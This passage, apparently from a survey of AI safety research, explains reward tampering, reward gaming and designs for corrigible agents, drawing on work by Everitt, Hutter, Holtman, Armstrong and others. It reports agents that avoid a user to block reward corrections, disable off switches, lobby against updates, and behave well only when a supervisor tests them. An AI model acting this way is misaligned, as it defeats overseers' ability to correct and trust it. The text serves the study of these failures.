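Ring and Orseau argue that some agents without a reward signal would use the box too. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations can have the box produce the observations that count as success. An agent that tries to predict its inputs can have the box produce a predictable sequence. Of the four kinds of agent they consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because it can learn nothing about the outside world from a program it wrote for the box.

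The program $d$ corresponds to $\Theta^O_t$ in Everitt and Hutter's diagram, but gives the agent more power because the box can overwrite the reward itself. An agent with fake diamonds on its lens can change only the image, and the reward function still determines the reward for that image.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. They argue that, in a simple special case, an optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. Once the box reports the maximum reward at every step, the agent can lose reward only if something alters its code. An agent that has tampered successfully may therefore still care a great deal about what people do to it.

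The argument that AIXI would take control of its reward channel predates the delusion box. GreaterWrong's short reference entry *Delusion Box* attributes the argument to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Exploiting a function that nobody has touched

An agent can also earn undeserved reward by exploiting a flawed reward function, without altering that function, the feedback or the sensors. This is called reward gaming. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, cite an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Instead of winning the race, it went round in a small circle, collecting points from the same targets and crashing into other boats. The scoring rule worked as written, but it was a poor measure of what the designers wanted.

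In the diagram, gaming follows the same path as honest work, $A_1\to S_2\to R_2$. Deleting that path to prevent gaming would also remove the agent's reason to do its task. The designer has to write or train a better reward function instead, and Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that their remedies for tampering leave that problem open.

The border between gaming and reward-input tampering is less sharp. The 2021 version of the reward-tampering paper classes input tampering as a special kind of gaming, because the reward function is unaltered and only its input is false. Two examples from the 2018 report are close to the border, one on each side. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might point its sensors at a clean part of the room. Its sensors work normally, so this is gaming unless the designers meant to restrict where the robot looks. A factory robot might put up coloured tape that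 makes its reward function register a finished job. The tape corrupts the relation between the work and its image, so this is input tampering.

The 2018 report had already proposed a way to search for both problems in a causal graph. For each function in the graph, the analyst asks whether its designers might have specified it wrongly, whether something could mislead it, and whether the agent or anything else could modify it. For each signal, the analyst asks whether it could be misleading and whether anything could improperly change it. When the designers program the reward function in advance, the graph has an intended arrow from the agent's action to the state and unintended arrows to the reward function, the reward signal and the observation.

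The arrow to the reward signal represents the most direct kind of tampering. Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator that monitors the memory of a suspicious process and notices that one variable matches its own reward almost perfectly. The administrator raises that variable far beyond its normal range, then encrypts the system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again. The later diagrams have no separate arrow from the action to the reward signal, so an analyst would have to treat this tampering as a change to the implemented reward function.

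These earlier graphs have no special nodes for decisions and utilities. They help an analyst find places where an agent could interfere, but they don't provide a graphical test of whether the agent would gain by interfering. The 2019 paper, which replaced the 2018 report, uses influence diagrams that make this test possible.

### Conditions that the designer supplies

Whether an agent's actions count as tampering depends on which part of the world the designer specifies as the implemented reward function, and on the conditions under which the designer says that function should operate and change. Formally, these conditions are a subset of all state-action pairs. In the first rocks-and-diamonds grid, the two conditions are that the agent must not walk around the user and must not step on the parameter tiles.

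The rules of the grid don't imply these conditions. If a puzzle designer used the same layout and rewards but described the two tiles as switches for the player to find, setting both to +1 and gathering everything would be the intended solution. The standard agent would behave exactly as before, but its behavior would not be considered tampering.

Watching for changes to the parameters cannot identify tampering either. A security system that recorded every change to the reward function would flag an agent that visits the user, although the visit legitimately causes both parameters to change. It would miss an agent that walks around her and gathers the rocks, which tampers by preventing a correction and so changes neither parameter.

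An incomplete list of conditions can therefore lead to bad outcomes. If the designer had forbidden only stepping on the parameter tiles, an agent could comply by avoiding the user and gathering the two rocks. Its observed reward would be 2 per step rather than 1, but its intended reward would be −2, the worst result in the table. Reward-input tampering poses the same problem, because someone has to decide how much a camera's view may vary.

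In the diagram, the arrow from the action to $\Theta^R_2$ represents both the user's corrections and the agent's tampering. The agent has to walk to the user to receive a correction, so preventing its actions from affecting the parameters would block corrections as well as tampering. The designer can instead keep that arrow and cut every path between the parameters and what the agent maximises. The agent then has no control incentive on the reward function, however the designer distinguishes correction from tampering, so it has no reason to resist or seek a correction.

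## Agents that judge the future by their present reward function

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to keep later changes to a reward function from affecting an agent's present objective. He was designing Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes reward. Such a program predicts the outcome of each course of action and scores the predicted outcomes with its current reward function. Everitt and Hutter, who think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward-function tampering, call his solution current-reward-function optimisation.

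### The change of objective

Let $m$ be the last step of the episode. At step $k$, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_t)$$

and a current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_k)$$

The two agents' objectives differ only in the subscript on $\Theta^R$. The standard agent evaluates each future state with the reward function in place at that time, while the other agent applies today's function to every future state. In the diagram for the first decision, arrows now run from $\Theta^R_1$ to all the rewards, and the arrow from $\Theta^R_2$ to $R_2$ is gone. This removes the tampering path $A_1\to\Theta^R_2\to R_2$ and leaves the path through the task, $A_1\to S_2\to R_2$. The agent would still gain if $\Theta^R_1$ gave higher rewards, but that function is already in place when the agent chooses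 its first action.

To plan this way, an agent needs a model that predicts future states and a reward function it can apply to those predictions. An agent that only receives a reward number from outside after each step has no such function. Everitt and colleagues note that the method is easiest to implement when the agent knows its reward function's parameters.

In the first rocks-and-diamonds grid, a standard agent sets both reward parameters to +1 and gathers all three objects. A current-reward-function agent evaluates the same plan with the initial function, which rewards rocks and penalises diamonds, and gets $2-1=1$ per step instead of 3. Gathering only the two rocks scores 2, so this agent has no incentive to rewrite the function to reward everything. But the initial function is wrong, and whether the agent lets the user correct it depends on how the agent expects to act after a correction.

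### Planning for a change of aim

A current-reward-function agent adopts a new objective whenever its reward function changes. It may spend ten steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction to its reward function, push them out again to make room for the diamond. Decision theorists call this behaviour time-inconsistent, because the agent's later choices defeat the purpose of its earlier ones.

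One kind of agent takes this into account when it plans. Everitt and Hutter call it TI-considering, with TI short for time-inconsistency. It works backwards from the last step, finding what it would do there in every possible state and under every possible reward function, and then uses those answers to choose the action for the step before. Its diagram treats the decision at each step as belonging to a separate agent with its own utility nodes. For the first of these agents, the diagram contains the path

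$$A_1\to\Theta^R_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R^1_3$$

where $R^1_3$ is the reward that the first step's function assigns to the state at step 3. The reward function at step 2 determines what the agent will try to do at step 2, and this affects a state that the agent cares about now. There may therefore be a control incentive on the future reward function.

This path runs through one of the agent's later actions. If all the agent's actions served the same objective, that would rule out an incentive to tamper. Here the later action may serve a different objective, and the agent can gain by preventing that. Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in 2008, predicting that agents would protect their reward functions so that their future selves would keep pursuing their present goals.

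The agent loses nothing from a change to its reward function if every policy that is best under the new function is also best under the old one, as when someone doubles all the rewards. But a TI-considering agent may work to avoid a correction that alters what it should do.

### Planning as if the aim will stay the same

The other kind of agent, which Everitt and Hutter call TI-ignoring, chooses its present action as if it would choose all its later actions to serve its present reward function. When the function changes, the agent plans again in the same way with the new one. It can therefore mispredict its own behaviour, and the design depends on this error.

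The diagram of this agent's objective shows it making every decision, with no information links from the later reward functions to the later decisions. No path leads from $\Theta^R_2$ to any reward that the agent counts, so the agent has no control incentive on $\Theta^R_2$. It gains nothing by altering or protecting its reward function. The program is also simpler because it compares policies by predicted states alone and doesn't have to predict future reward functions.

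The two agents behave differently in the grid. The shortest route from the starting tile to any object crosses the user's tile, and going around her takes two extra moves.

| | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score per step after crossing the user's tile | −1 | 2 |
| Predicted score per step after going around her | 2 | 2, but two moves later |
| Choice | go around | cross |
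| What the agent gathers | 2 rocks | 1 diamond |
| Observed reward per step | 2 | 1 |
| Intended reward per step | −2 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent predicts that it will gather the diamond if the user corrects its reward function. Its present function scores the diamond at −1, so it goes around the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers the rocks. The TI-ignoring agent also sets out to gather the rocks, but it expects to gather them whichever route it takes, so it takes the shorter one. The user corrects its reward function on the way, and from then on it plans to gather the diamond.

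The good result depends partly on where the user stands. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user or look for her, so a user who wants to correct it has to be able to reach it. If she stood in a far corner, the agent would walk straight to the rocks and score −2 on the intended task, as the TI-considering agent does.

### Three assumptions

Everitt and Hutter's conclusions depend on up to three assumptions, each of which appears in the diagram as a missing arrow.

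- The reward function is private. It affects the world only through the agent's own actions, so no arrow runs from $\Theta^R_t$ to a later state.
- The reward function is uninformative. Knowing it does not help anyone predict how the world will change.
- The reward function is state-based. The score that today's function gives to a future step depends on the state at that step, and not on which reward function is in force then.

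If all three conditions hold, a TI-considering agent's only possible control incentive on its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no control incentive on its reward function, and this result requires only privacy and state-based rewards.

The reward function is not private if other parties can inspect it. An agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince a trading partner that the agent will cooperate. The agent gains from the partner's response, which is part of the state, so even a TI-ignoring agent could have this incentive.

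The second assumption fails if a correction reveals something about the world. For example, a user who changes the agent's reward function to favour diamonds may be about to open a diamond mine. A TI-considering agent could gain by provoking a correction to learn the user's plans. The TI-ignoring agent is unaffected, because it plans as if it will not observe the later reward functions when it makes its later decisions.

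The third assumption would fail if a designer wrote a function that rewarded "a high reading on the reward program at each step". Scoring the future with today's function would then give the agent the same objective as the standard agent, because today's function would depend on tomorrow's. This agent and a TI-ignoring agent would gain equally from altering tomorrow's program.

Everitt and Hutter accept that these assumptions will often hold only in part. They value the assumptions mainly as a list for designers to check case by case, and say that designers could easily miss them without a causal model.

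### Learning under interruption

The TI-ignoring agent takes its central idea from earlier work on off switches. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot could learn from these shutdowns that outdoor work brings less reward and stay indoors, although the operator never meant to change its task.

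Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy and leave the environment as it was. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, each moves its estimate towards a target:

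$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later reward. Q-learning updates as if the best available action will come next, whether or not it does. Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, even if an operator forced it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also showed that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

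Their counterexample for agents that count interruptions has two states and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.5$. In the first state, one action earns 0.9 and leaves the agent there. The other earns 1 and leads to the second state, where the agent could earn 1 again but an operator may force it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, the agent moves on, because moving on earns a discounted total of 2 and staying earns 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, moving on is worth at most 1.75, so the agent stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

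The proofs for the two algorithms require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. The probability of interruption must therefore start below 1 and rise towards it slowly enough to allow this exploration.

Interrupting an agent changes its later actions directly, and correcting its reward function changes them indirectly. Everitt and Hutter suggest from this parallel that some versions of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering and Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring. The parallel covers only how an agent responds to a change in its later behaviour. Q-learning still receives $r$ from outside, so a Q-learner trained on the observed reward in the rocks-and-diamonds grid would learn to set both parameters to +1, like any standard agent.

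### Experiments with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any process that makes the executed action differ from the one the policy selected, such as a supervisor's veto, a faulty motor or self-inflicted damage. They distinguish two ways an agent can gain by working around such a process. It can steer towards states where the process interferes less, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can shape the policy itself, for instance so that an inspector finds nothing wrong with it.

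A comparison of four learning algorithms found that Q-learning and "virtual Sarsa", which uses Orseau and Armstrong's repair, converge to the policy that would be best if nothing modified their actions. Ordinary or "empirical" Sarsa allows for modifications at later steps but not at the current one, so it can have an incentive to influence whether its later actions are modified, but not to compensate for a modification of its current action. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and favour those that earn the most in total, can have both incentives. Earlier researchers had guessed that whether an algorithm ignores modifications depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following. Virtual Sarsa does learn about that policy and still ignores modifications, so that explanation fails.

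In one experiment, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but gets the other one 10% of the time. Completing the simulated task earns a reward of 0, and exploiting a flaw in it earns 1. Completing the real task earns 2, and exploiting a flaw in it earns 3. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor runs its policy on the simulated one. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs led to the same behaviour.

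| Learner | Task chosen | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | real | exploit | exploit (aborted) | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploit | exploit (aborted) | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | real | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

An honest policy that chose the real task and completed whichever task it got would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies did better by behaving well only in the simulation. Q-learning did worst, since the supervisor caught it nearly every time. Langlois and Everitt still argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable here, because the supervisor can learn from their failures that the reward function has a flaw.

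They also used two small grids adapted from earlier work by Jan Leike and colleagues. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky on the route gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The result for virtual Sarsa is less certain because some of its runs alternated between strategies late in training.

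The learner failed to account for modified actions in both grids, which produced the good result in one and the bad result in the other. Designers can sometimes get both good results by choosing which action changes the learner treats as part of the environment. If the whisky grid recorded the move that the agent selected instead of the random move it made, Q-learning would treat drunkenness as part of the environment and learn to avoid the bottle. This works only if the change depends solely on what the policy would do in the current state, so it would not work for the supervisor in the first experiment, who examines the policy's behaviour in a different state.

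### Planning in a deliberately false world

In his 2021 paper, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman uses a different method to reach nearly the same design as the TI-ignoring agent. He gives each agent two diagrams, one for a learning world and one for a planning world. The agent acts in and observes the learning world. The planning world is a model that its designers can deliberately make false. The agent finds the action that scores best in the planning world and takes it in the real one.

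In Holtman's main example, people use a terminal to send the agent new reward functions. The present function gives a reward of 1 for each paperclip. The agent can use its step to make 10 paperclips or to enter a function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ at every later step. An agent with an accurate planning world enters the huge function, and would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman's safer agent uses a planning world in which the function from the first step scores every later state, regardless of what is entered at the terminal. This agent would lose 10 paperclips by entering the huge function and gain nothing.

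Holtman builds a stop button in the same way. The real button halts the agent, but in the planning world, pressing the button has no effect on what the agent can do. Because the design separates what the agent learns from what it plans with, the agent can have an accurate record of how people use the button and still plan as if the button did nothing.

An earlier version gets the same behaviour by adding a term to the reward formula. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) applies this term whenever people replace the reward function. It equals the future reward the agent could have expected under the old function minus what it can expect under the new one, so the agent neither gains nor loses by the replacement. Holtman proved that the agent always takes the action that would be best if its present function were never going to change.

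He tested this agent in a simulated car factory over 25 steps. The initial function gave a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth step, people would switch to a function that gave −2 for each petrol car, but the agent could delay the switch by giving up a tenth of its output to lobby. An ordinary agent lobbied at every level of lobbying power above zero, and with enough power it prevented the switch permanently. The agent with the compensating reward never lobbied.

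In a second version of the factory, lobbying came back. Here, people who send a new function and see no change in production conclude that the system is broken, and after three more steps they disable the petrol machinery by force. The agent actually obeys the new function, so this attack never happens. But the agent plans as if it will keep making petrol cars after the switch, so it expects an attack to follow any use of the terminal and can gain by delaying that use. It lobbied when each act of lobbying produced a delay of between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step. At 1.0 and above it stopped, apparently because it expected to be able to hold off the attack itself.

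The path criterion accounts for this. The agent has no control incentive on the signal from the terminal. But the people's decision to use the terminal is part of the state, and in the agent's model, that decision leads to a loss of cars. False beliefs about one variable can create new incentives on other variables that interact with it.

Planning as if the present function were permanent also wastes resources. When Holtman offered the agent the chance to expand petrol production just before the switch, it stopped work to build machinery it never used. In another run, the agent skipped maintenance that the electric-car machinery needed at the third step, and soon after the switch the factory could make no electric cars. Holtman compares the agent to a government office that applies a policy in full until the day it lapses. Adding a penalty for neglecting maintenance to the initial reward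 function solves the second problem, but the designers have to foresee which equipment the agent will need under a later function.

Other incentives remain because the terminal is a physical object. An agent short of metal might take it apart, so *Counterfactual Planning* recommends placing it far from the factory and giving the agent cheaper supplies nearby. An agent could also build a second agent to help with its task, and would have no reason to give it a terminal or stop button. Holtman regards the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved.

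### Correction and accident

An agent that doesn't resist its designers' changes also won't resist changes by anyone else. The Alignment Forum post *Vulnerabilities in CDT and TI-unaware agents* points out that one could change a TI-ignoring agent's values by offering it a single unit of utility to accept the change. The agent expects to go on pursuing its present aim either way, so it counts the extra unit as pure gain. The post concludes that such agents are "terribly unsafe".

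The grid illustrates the objection. Suppose the user has corrected the function, and someone then places a bonus on the rock parameter's tile that is worth slightly more than the detour to collect it. A TI-ignoring agent collects the bonus, which flips the rock parameter to +1. It then gathers all three objects, for an intended reward of −1 per step. A TI-considering agent foresees this outcome, scores it at −1 with its corrected function, and declines any bonus too small to make up for the loss. The TI-ignoring agent had no control incentive on the parameter, which changed only as a side effect of collecting the bonus.

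According to Everitt and Hutter, the choice between the two agents depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. A TI-considering agent protects whatever reward function it has, even one that was wrong from the start or that an accident has corrupted. A TI-ignoring agent does not protect its reward function, so the user can reverse a bad change as easily as someone else made it, provided that she notices in time and the agent has not yet done lasting harm. Designers who expect to make mistakes therefore have reason to prefer the TI-ignoring agent, but they then have to guard access to its reward function themselves.

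## Learning the objective from evidence the agent cannot bias

An agent that plans as if its current reward function were permanent will accept a correction but can't prepare for one. If it instead treats each correction as evidence about an objective it doesn't yet fully know, it can plan for what it may learn. But an agent that acts while it learns may be able to steer the learning towards an objective that is easier to satisfy.

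*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child choosing a career. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right aim, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 if medicine is. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever aim that parent names. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. The child still asks her to get the more rewarding aim, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet judged by either aim alone, asking the mother is one point worse.

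### Two conditions on a learning process

A learning process is a rule that takes the whole history $h$ of actions and observations and returns a probability for each reward function $R$. Armstrong and colleagues call the process uninfluenceable if its conclusions are really conclusions about the environment $\mu$. Formally, there must be some fixed assignment $P(R\mid\mu)$ of reward functions to environments such that, for every history,

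$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The environment then determines the right reward function before the agent acts. The agent's actions affect only how much it learns about that function. The reward function it learns, averaged over everything it might observe, is the same whatever policy it follows.

A process that meets only this last condition, about the average, is unriggable. The child's case shows that the classification depends on what the agent believes as well as on how it learns. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, because the child expects the same even chance of either aim whomever it asks. But it is not uninfluenceable, because when the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent decides the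 aim. If the child knows in advance that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. Either way, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. The program still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

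They also proved that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart leads to the same optimal behaviour, so the chess program would still throw its games. Being uninfluenceable therefore protects whatever link between the world and the objective the designers have set up, even if that link is wrong.

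A small grid experiment modelled the career example. Money lies one step above the agent and a stethoscope one step below. The father is one step to the left and the mother two steps to the right, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. Before asking either parent, the agent gives the two aims equal weight. The experiment treated the mother's answer as correct and compared a standard learner with one built to pursue whichever aim she would name if asked.

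| What the agent believes | What the standard learner does | Reward it expects | Its reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the other learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin flip | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
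| Both give the same answer, either equally likely | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard learner walks to the mother to hear something it already knows, because the reward changes only when it hears it. In the second row, it avoids asking a question because the answer would lower its reward.

### Direct learning

Everitt and Hutter describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In direct learning, the agent maximises the intended reward itself,

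$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_*)$$

although it never observes $\Theta^R_*$. It starts with a prior over possible intended reward functions and updates it by Bayes' rule on data $D_t$ from the user, which might be corrections, demonstrations or spoken instructions. The best-known design of this kind is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. It treats the task as a game in which a person and a machine share one reward function and only the person knows it. Such games now usually go by the name of assistance games.

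The diagram has no node for an implemented reward function, and no arrow runs from an action to $\Theta^R_*$. What the agent can affect is the data, by this path:

$$A_1\to D_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$$

The path runs through the agent's own later action, and both actions serve the same objective. The agent can therefore gain from the data only by learning from them. Everitt and Hutter's claim is that the only control incentive a direct learner may have on the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. Three assumptions support it, adapted from those for current-reward-function agents:

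- The data affect the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, say, a maintenance crew also receives the user's corrections and acts on them, because the agent could then gain from what the crew does.
- The intended reward function has no direct influence on the state, so the data carry no news about how the world will change.
- The intended reward does not depend on the data themselves.

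In the first rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that knows the user's updates are trustworthy goes to her as soon as possible and then gathers the diamond. It would gain nothing by stepping on the parameter tiles, since flipping a tile doesn't change what she wants. A direct learner also ignores sources it knows to be unreliable. In the earlier example of the expert and the fool, if it has already heard the expert say "diamond", it would learn nothing from the fool, so it spends both actions looking for a diamond.

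For each future it imagines, a direct learner has to work out what it would have learned about the intended reward function along the way. An easy mistake is to program the agent to score every imagined future with its best guess from the data so far. Everitt and Hutter point out that this produces an agent that ignores future changes of aim.

### The incentive for information

It is usually good for an agent to find out more about its task, but the claim about direct learning does not limit how the agent does so. Everitt and Hutter themselves give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

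Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step once it knows what the user wants, and nothing before then. The user is busy and will answer in eight steps. Pressing her until she answers takes only one step, so the agent gains 7 in reward by doing so. It will press her unless it expects the intended reward function to penalize the harassment by at least 7. A direct learner whose hypotheses include such a penalty has some reason not to press her. In the grid, every hypothesis concerns only rocks and diamonds, so the learner has no such reason.

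An assistant can also get more information about a user's preferences by showing her something false. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a person choosing between two CPU machines on a computing cluster, with only a weak preference between their brands. Her assistant will later have to choose for her between a CPU machine and a GPU machine, where her preference is strong. Her own choice between the two CPU machines would not reveal that stronger preference, but it does if the assistant alters the display so that one of them appears to be a GPU machine.

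This assistant has the same objective as the person it helps. Emmons and colleagues proved that in some of these games, under every optimal pair of policies, either the assistant interferes with what the person sees or the person sometimes acts against her immediate preference in order to signal to the assistant. If both can send each other messages freely, at least one optimal pair requires neither. But messages take time, and people and assistants misunderstand each other, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to matter in practice even when the assistant can send text.

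### Relying on a model of the user

A direct learner never sees the intended reward, so it cannot tell from experience whether it is interpreting the user correctly. The designers therefore have to specify the likelihood, which is the probability of each piece of data given each possible intended reward function. They often assume Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is the option's value to that person and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose well. Tampered data may not follow this rule. If the likelihood doesn't account for tampering, the agent will mistake a corrupted message for the user's choice and draw the wrong conclusion about the intended reward.

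The assumed model of human error also affects what the agent tells people. Emmons and colleagues describe a user choosing between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact value, while a short summary says only which setting is better. With $\beta=1$, a Boltzmann-rational user who reads the summary compares an expected value of 4 with 0 and gets 3.93 on average. If she reads the manual, she gets 3.86 on average, because she often errs when the difference is only 1. An assistant that assumes this model will therefore hide the manual.

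A mistaken model of the objective can do much more damage. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey describes a game in which a machine chooses between a gamble worth $2-52\theta$ and a safe option worth 1. The person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, each equally likely, and advises the machine. In one machine out of ten, a programmer's sign error has changed the formula for the gamble to $2+52\theta$. That machine always gambles, because it calculates that the gamble is worth at least 2 whatever the advice. This loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The person never gains more than 2 in a game, so she loses on average whatever she advises.

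An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey, because by its own calculations the faulty machine has no reason to stop. If the designers force the machine to obey, the person can advise playing safe and then order a shutdown if it gambles anyway, for an expected value of 0.9. Even this fails when the machine can take a route that avoids the switch. Earlier theorems showed that uncertainty about the objective makes a machine defer to people, but Carey notes that they assume it draws correct conclusions from the evidence. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which such a learner never keeps running when an attentive human would ask it to shut down. These include that people never request a shutdown needlessly and that the learner has access to what they have observed.

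This is a serious limitation, since people most need to correct a machine when something in its design is wrong. A direct learner ignores any update it judges uninformative. That judgement is right if the learner's model is right, but if the model is wrong, the learner may ignore an update that would have exposed the error.

### The reward function that would have been

In the other construction, the agent learns from corrections as it observes them, and the designer doesn't need to supply a likelihood. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a reward written in an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write there an hour from now, it can write the message itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the message, because a forged message isn't evidence of what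 that person would have written.

In general, the designers choose a fixed policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ that should have little influence on the user. The agent maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\tilde\Theta^R_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the actual state and $\tilde\Theta^R_t$ is the reward function that the user's updates would have produced by step $t$ had the agent followed $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. The diagram pairs an actual world with a hypothetical one, as for the counterfactual oracle. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to $\tilde\Theta^R_t$. To evaluate a plan, the agent goes through these steps:

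1. Predict the states and the updates to the implemented reward function that would follow from the plan.
2. Infer from them what the user intends.
3. Replay the episode with $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ choosing the actions, and record the reward functions that result.
4. Score the states from step 1 with the reward functions from step 3.

The implemented reward function still matters to the agent as evidence, by the path $A_1\to\Theta^R_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$, which again runs through a later action. If reward functions are private, uninformative about the world and state-based, as defined for current-reward-function agents, then the agent's only possible control incentive on the implemented function is to make it more informative about its hypothetical counterpart. The worry about forceful questioning therefore applies here too.

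In the grid, let $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ walk to the user and stay with her. An agent that has explored enough to know how she sets the parameters predicts that, under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, they would reward diamonds and penalise rocks. It gathers the diamond without having to visit her first.

The user's updates are observable, so the agent can learn how she makes them. This works only if she would respond by the same rules in both worlds. The designers also use a good deal of judgement in choosing $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. In the career experiment, the mother's answer counted because the better learner's safe policy walked right, to her, and the father's would have counted if it had walked left.

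The agent can also disregard a genuine correction, and is most likely to do so when its own mistake prompted the correction. Suppose the agent blocks a doorway with rocks while doing its task, and the user sends a new reward function that penalises this. Under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, the agent would have stood beside her all day and blocked nothing, so she would never have sent the update, and the agent therefore disregards it.

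### The cost of planning for what one may learn

Both constructions can take a great deal of computation. Carey calls Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions intractable, and practical approximations bring back the risk of a faulty model. Emmons and colleagues note that finding optimal policies for assistance games in which each side sees only part of the world is NEXP-hard, meaning that it takes at least exponential time in the worst case.

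Approximate methods have nevertheless scaled to much larger problems. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used small grids with at most about ten possible objectives, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$. These methods perform well in tests but had no proof that they find the best way to play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) develops learning methods aimed at such a guarantee for a subclass of assistance games called communication games.

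### Leaving a way to replace the learning process

Unlike agents that ignore future changes of aim, uninfluenceable learners can prepare for several possible objectives at once, which may make them more careful about side effects. But they can also disregard the user. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to get a lot right in advance.

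Everitt and Hutter propose combining the two approaches. The agent plans for every conclusion its current learning process might reach, but as if that process will never change. It then has no reason to stop the user from replacing the process, just as a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to stop her from replacing its reward function. If the learning goes wrong, she can install a process that always returns the current implemented reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring one. The combination seems to me better than either part alone, but it shares the TI-ignoring agent's weakness, since anyone else who can reach the learning process can replace it too.

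*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts from an arbitrary goal and builds a version that accepts updates. At each step the agent chooses an action and also whether to accept or reject an update. Its reward is

$$Q(s,a_0)+\delta\,\mathbb{1}[\text{accept}]$$

where $Q(s,a_0)$ is the long-run value, under the original goal, of taking the action and rejecting the update. The agent gets this value whether it rejects the update or not, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. If rejecting costs nothing, then an action that spends anything on preventing updates only lowers $Q$. Unlike an uninfluenceable learner, this agent doesn't need to regard an update as evidence of anything in order to accept it.

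### Objectives that leave out a protected variable

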